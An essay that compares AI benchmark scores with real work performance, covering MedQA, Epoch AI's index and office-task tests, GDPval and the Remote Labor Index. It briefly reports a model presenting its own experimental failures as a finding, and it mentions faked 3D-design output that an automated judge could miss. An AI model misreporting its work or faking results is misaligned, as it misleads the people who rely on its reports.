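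The matching is another weak point, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge. If the answer to a question is aspirin for a suspected heart attack, the search could return notes about patients who take aspirin to prevent a stroke, a decision based on different reasoning. MedQA also supplies possible answers, unlike real notes, and every model's accuracy fell when the researchers added more options to the questions. Real notes mention many more medical concepts, most of them irrelevant to the decision, and MedQA emphasises diagnosis over treatment.

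The experiment is best taken as showing that such a check is feasible. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals run the check on their own records and publish only the results, which would protect patients' privacy. Developers could then choose the benchmarks that best predict performance in hospitals like those they want to serve.

### A tie on an index and a 17-point gap at work

The research group Epoch AI has compared models' benchmark scores with their performance on its own office work. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. People graded the work by hand against the standard for employees. Astra averaged 65%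 and Fable 82%, but no model met the standard on any task.

Such averages rest on little evidence. The October round of the same test had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research on data centres (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt per task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises that round without giving the number of graders.

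If the November average also comes from 11 tasks, each task is worth about nine points, and two tasks could account for the whole gap. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, and the 95% interval around the 17-point gap would run from about 0 to 34. Fable probably was better at this work, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

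In October, as in November, the order of the two leading models on the index did not match their order on the tasks, though the mismatch was smaller. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65% on the tasks, while Astra led on the index by 169 to 166.

The percentages are shares of the points on a grading sheet, and some points are easier than others, so a score of 65% does not mean that a model can do 65% of the job. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models. A supervisor would have rejected the report however good the rest was. Hong and colleagues state that every task with a score like this would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it.

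### When scores predict well, and why they stop

Other comparisons are much more favorable to benchmarks. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (Schaeffer, Koura et al., 2025) compared scores on 160 benchmarks with the preferences of more than 2,000 people who had judged the models' conversations, and found that most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with those preferences. The 2024 paper on MixEval, a benchmark made of items picked from older benchmarks to match questions that people ask online, reported a correlation of 0.96 between MixEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's.

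The first of these studies covered only four models, all chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Any measure that improves steadily with model size would rank them in the same order, so the agreement is weak evidence that a particular benchmark captures what people like. A few of the human judgements, including some about safety, moved in the opposite direction from the benchmark scores.

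As with correlations between benchmarks, the result depends on which models are included. Suppose a model's success at some job equals its benchmark score plus an error that is independent of the score and has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the scores themselves have a standard deviation of s, the correlation between score and success is

r = s / √(s² + 10²).

For a mixed group of weak and strong models, s might be 20, which gives a correlation of 0.89. For a few leading models, s might be 2, and the correlation falls to 0.20. The benchmark is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes only from the choice of models.

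The same assumptions make Epoch's result look less strange. The difference between two models' errors has a standard deviation of about 14 points (10 × √2), so nearly a quarter of pairs with identical scores would differ by 17 points or more at the job. A benchmark could correlate at 0.89 with real performance across the whole market and still be no help to a buyer choosing between the two best models, which is often when buyers look at scores most closely.

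Larger differences on Epoch's index seem to go with differences in performance on paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the results are acceptable. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the projects, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Those two models had also tied on Epoch's index, at 169, while Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give 174 for Fable 5.2. Three models are too few to establish a relation.

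### Choices in the outside measure

A comparison of this kind treats the outside measure as the standard, although someone had to design that measure too. Epoch dropped a chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Adding one task with a score of 100% to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average only to 68%. But the decision matters a good deal for the claim that no model met the standard on any task, because tasks that a model can do may be removed from the set.

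The same models can also rank differently on different samples of work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in the same month that Epoch's graders put it 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to be worth the money, and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. Epoch's tasks come from one research organisation. Both rankings may be right about the work they cover, but neither would show which model is best for a hospital. Kan and colleagues also call Astra bad at software engineering, so their overall winner may be the wrong choice for a software company.

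A benchmark's rule for success can matter as much as its choice of work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, and found that the best models were approaching the quality of industry experts. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that when the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of projects. GDPval uses separate tasks, while the Remote Labor Index uses whole projects and requires work that a reasonable client would accept. A report that is nearly as good as an expert's may therefore do well on GDPval but fail on the Remote Labor Index.

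Tests based on professional work can become less like that work as they are developed. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes APEX-Agents, for which bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote the tasks. The benchmark's makers then used language models to help make the tasks harder, and Epoch AI considers it unclear how closely the revised tasks still resemble these professionals' daily work.

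Grading is the main practical obstacle. Forty people judged the work for the Remote Labor Index at its launch, which is expensive, and an LLM judge is a doubtful substitute. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the example of a faked image of a 3D design. A judge has to open the project and inspect its geometry to catch the fake, which a model that cannot reliably use the software will not do. For GDPval, OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. That may be good enough to compare a weak model with a strong one, but if two models are nearly level, the grader's biases could decide which appears to be better at the job.
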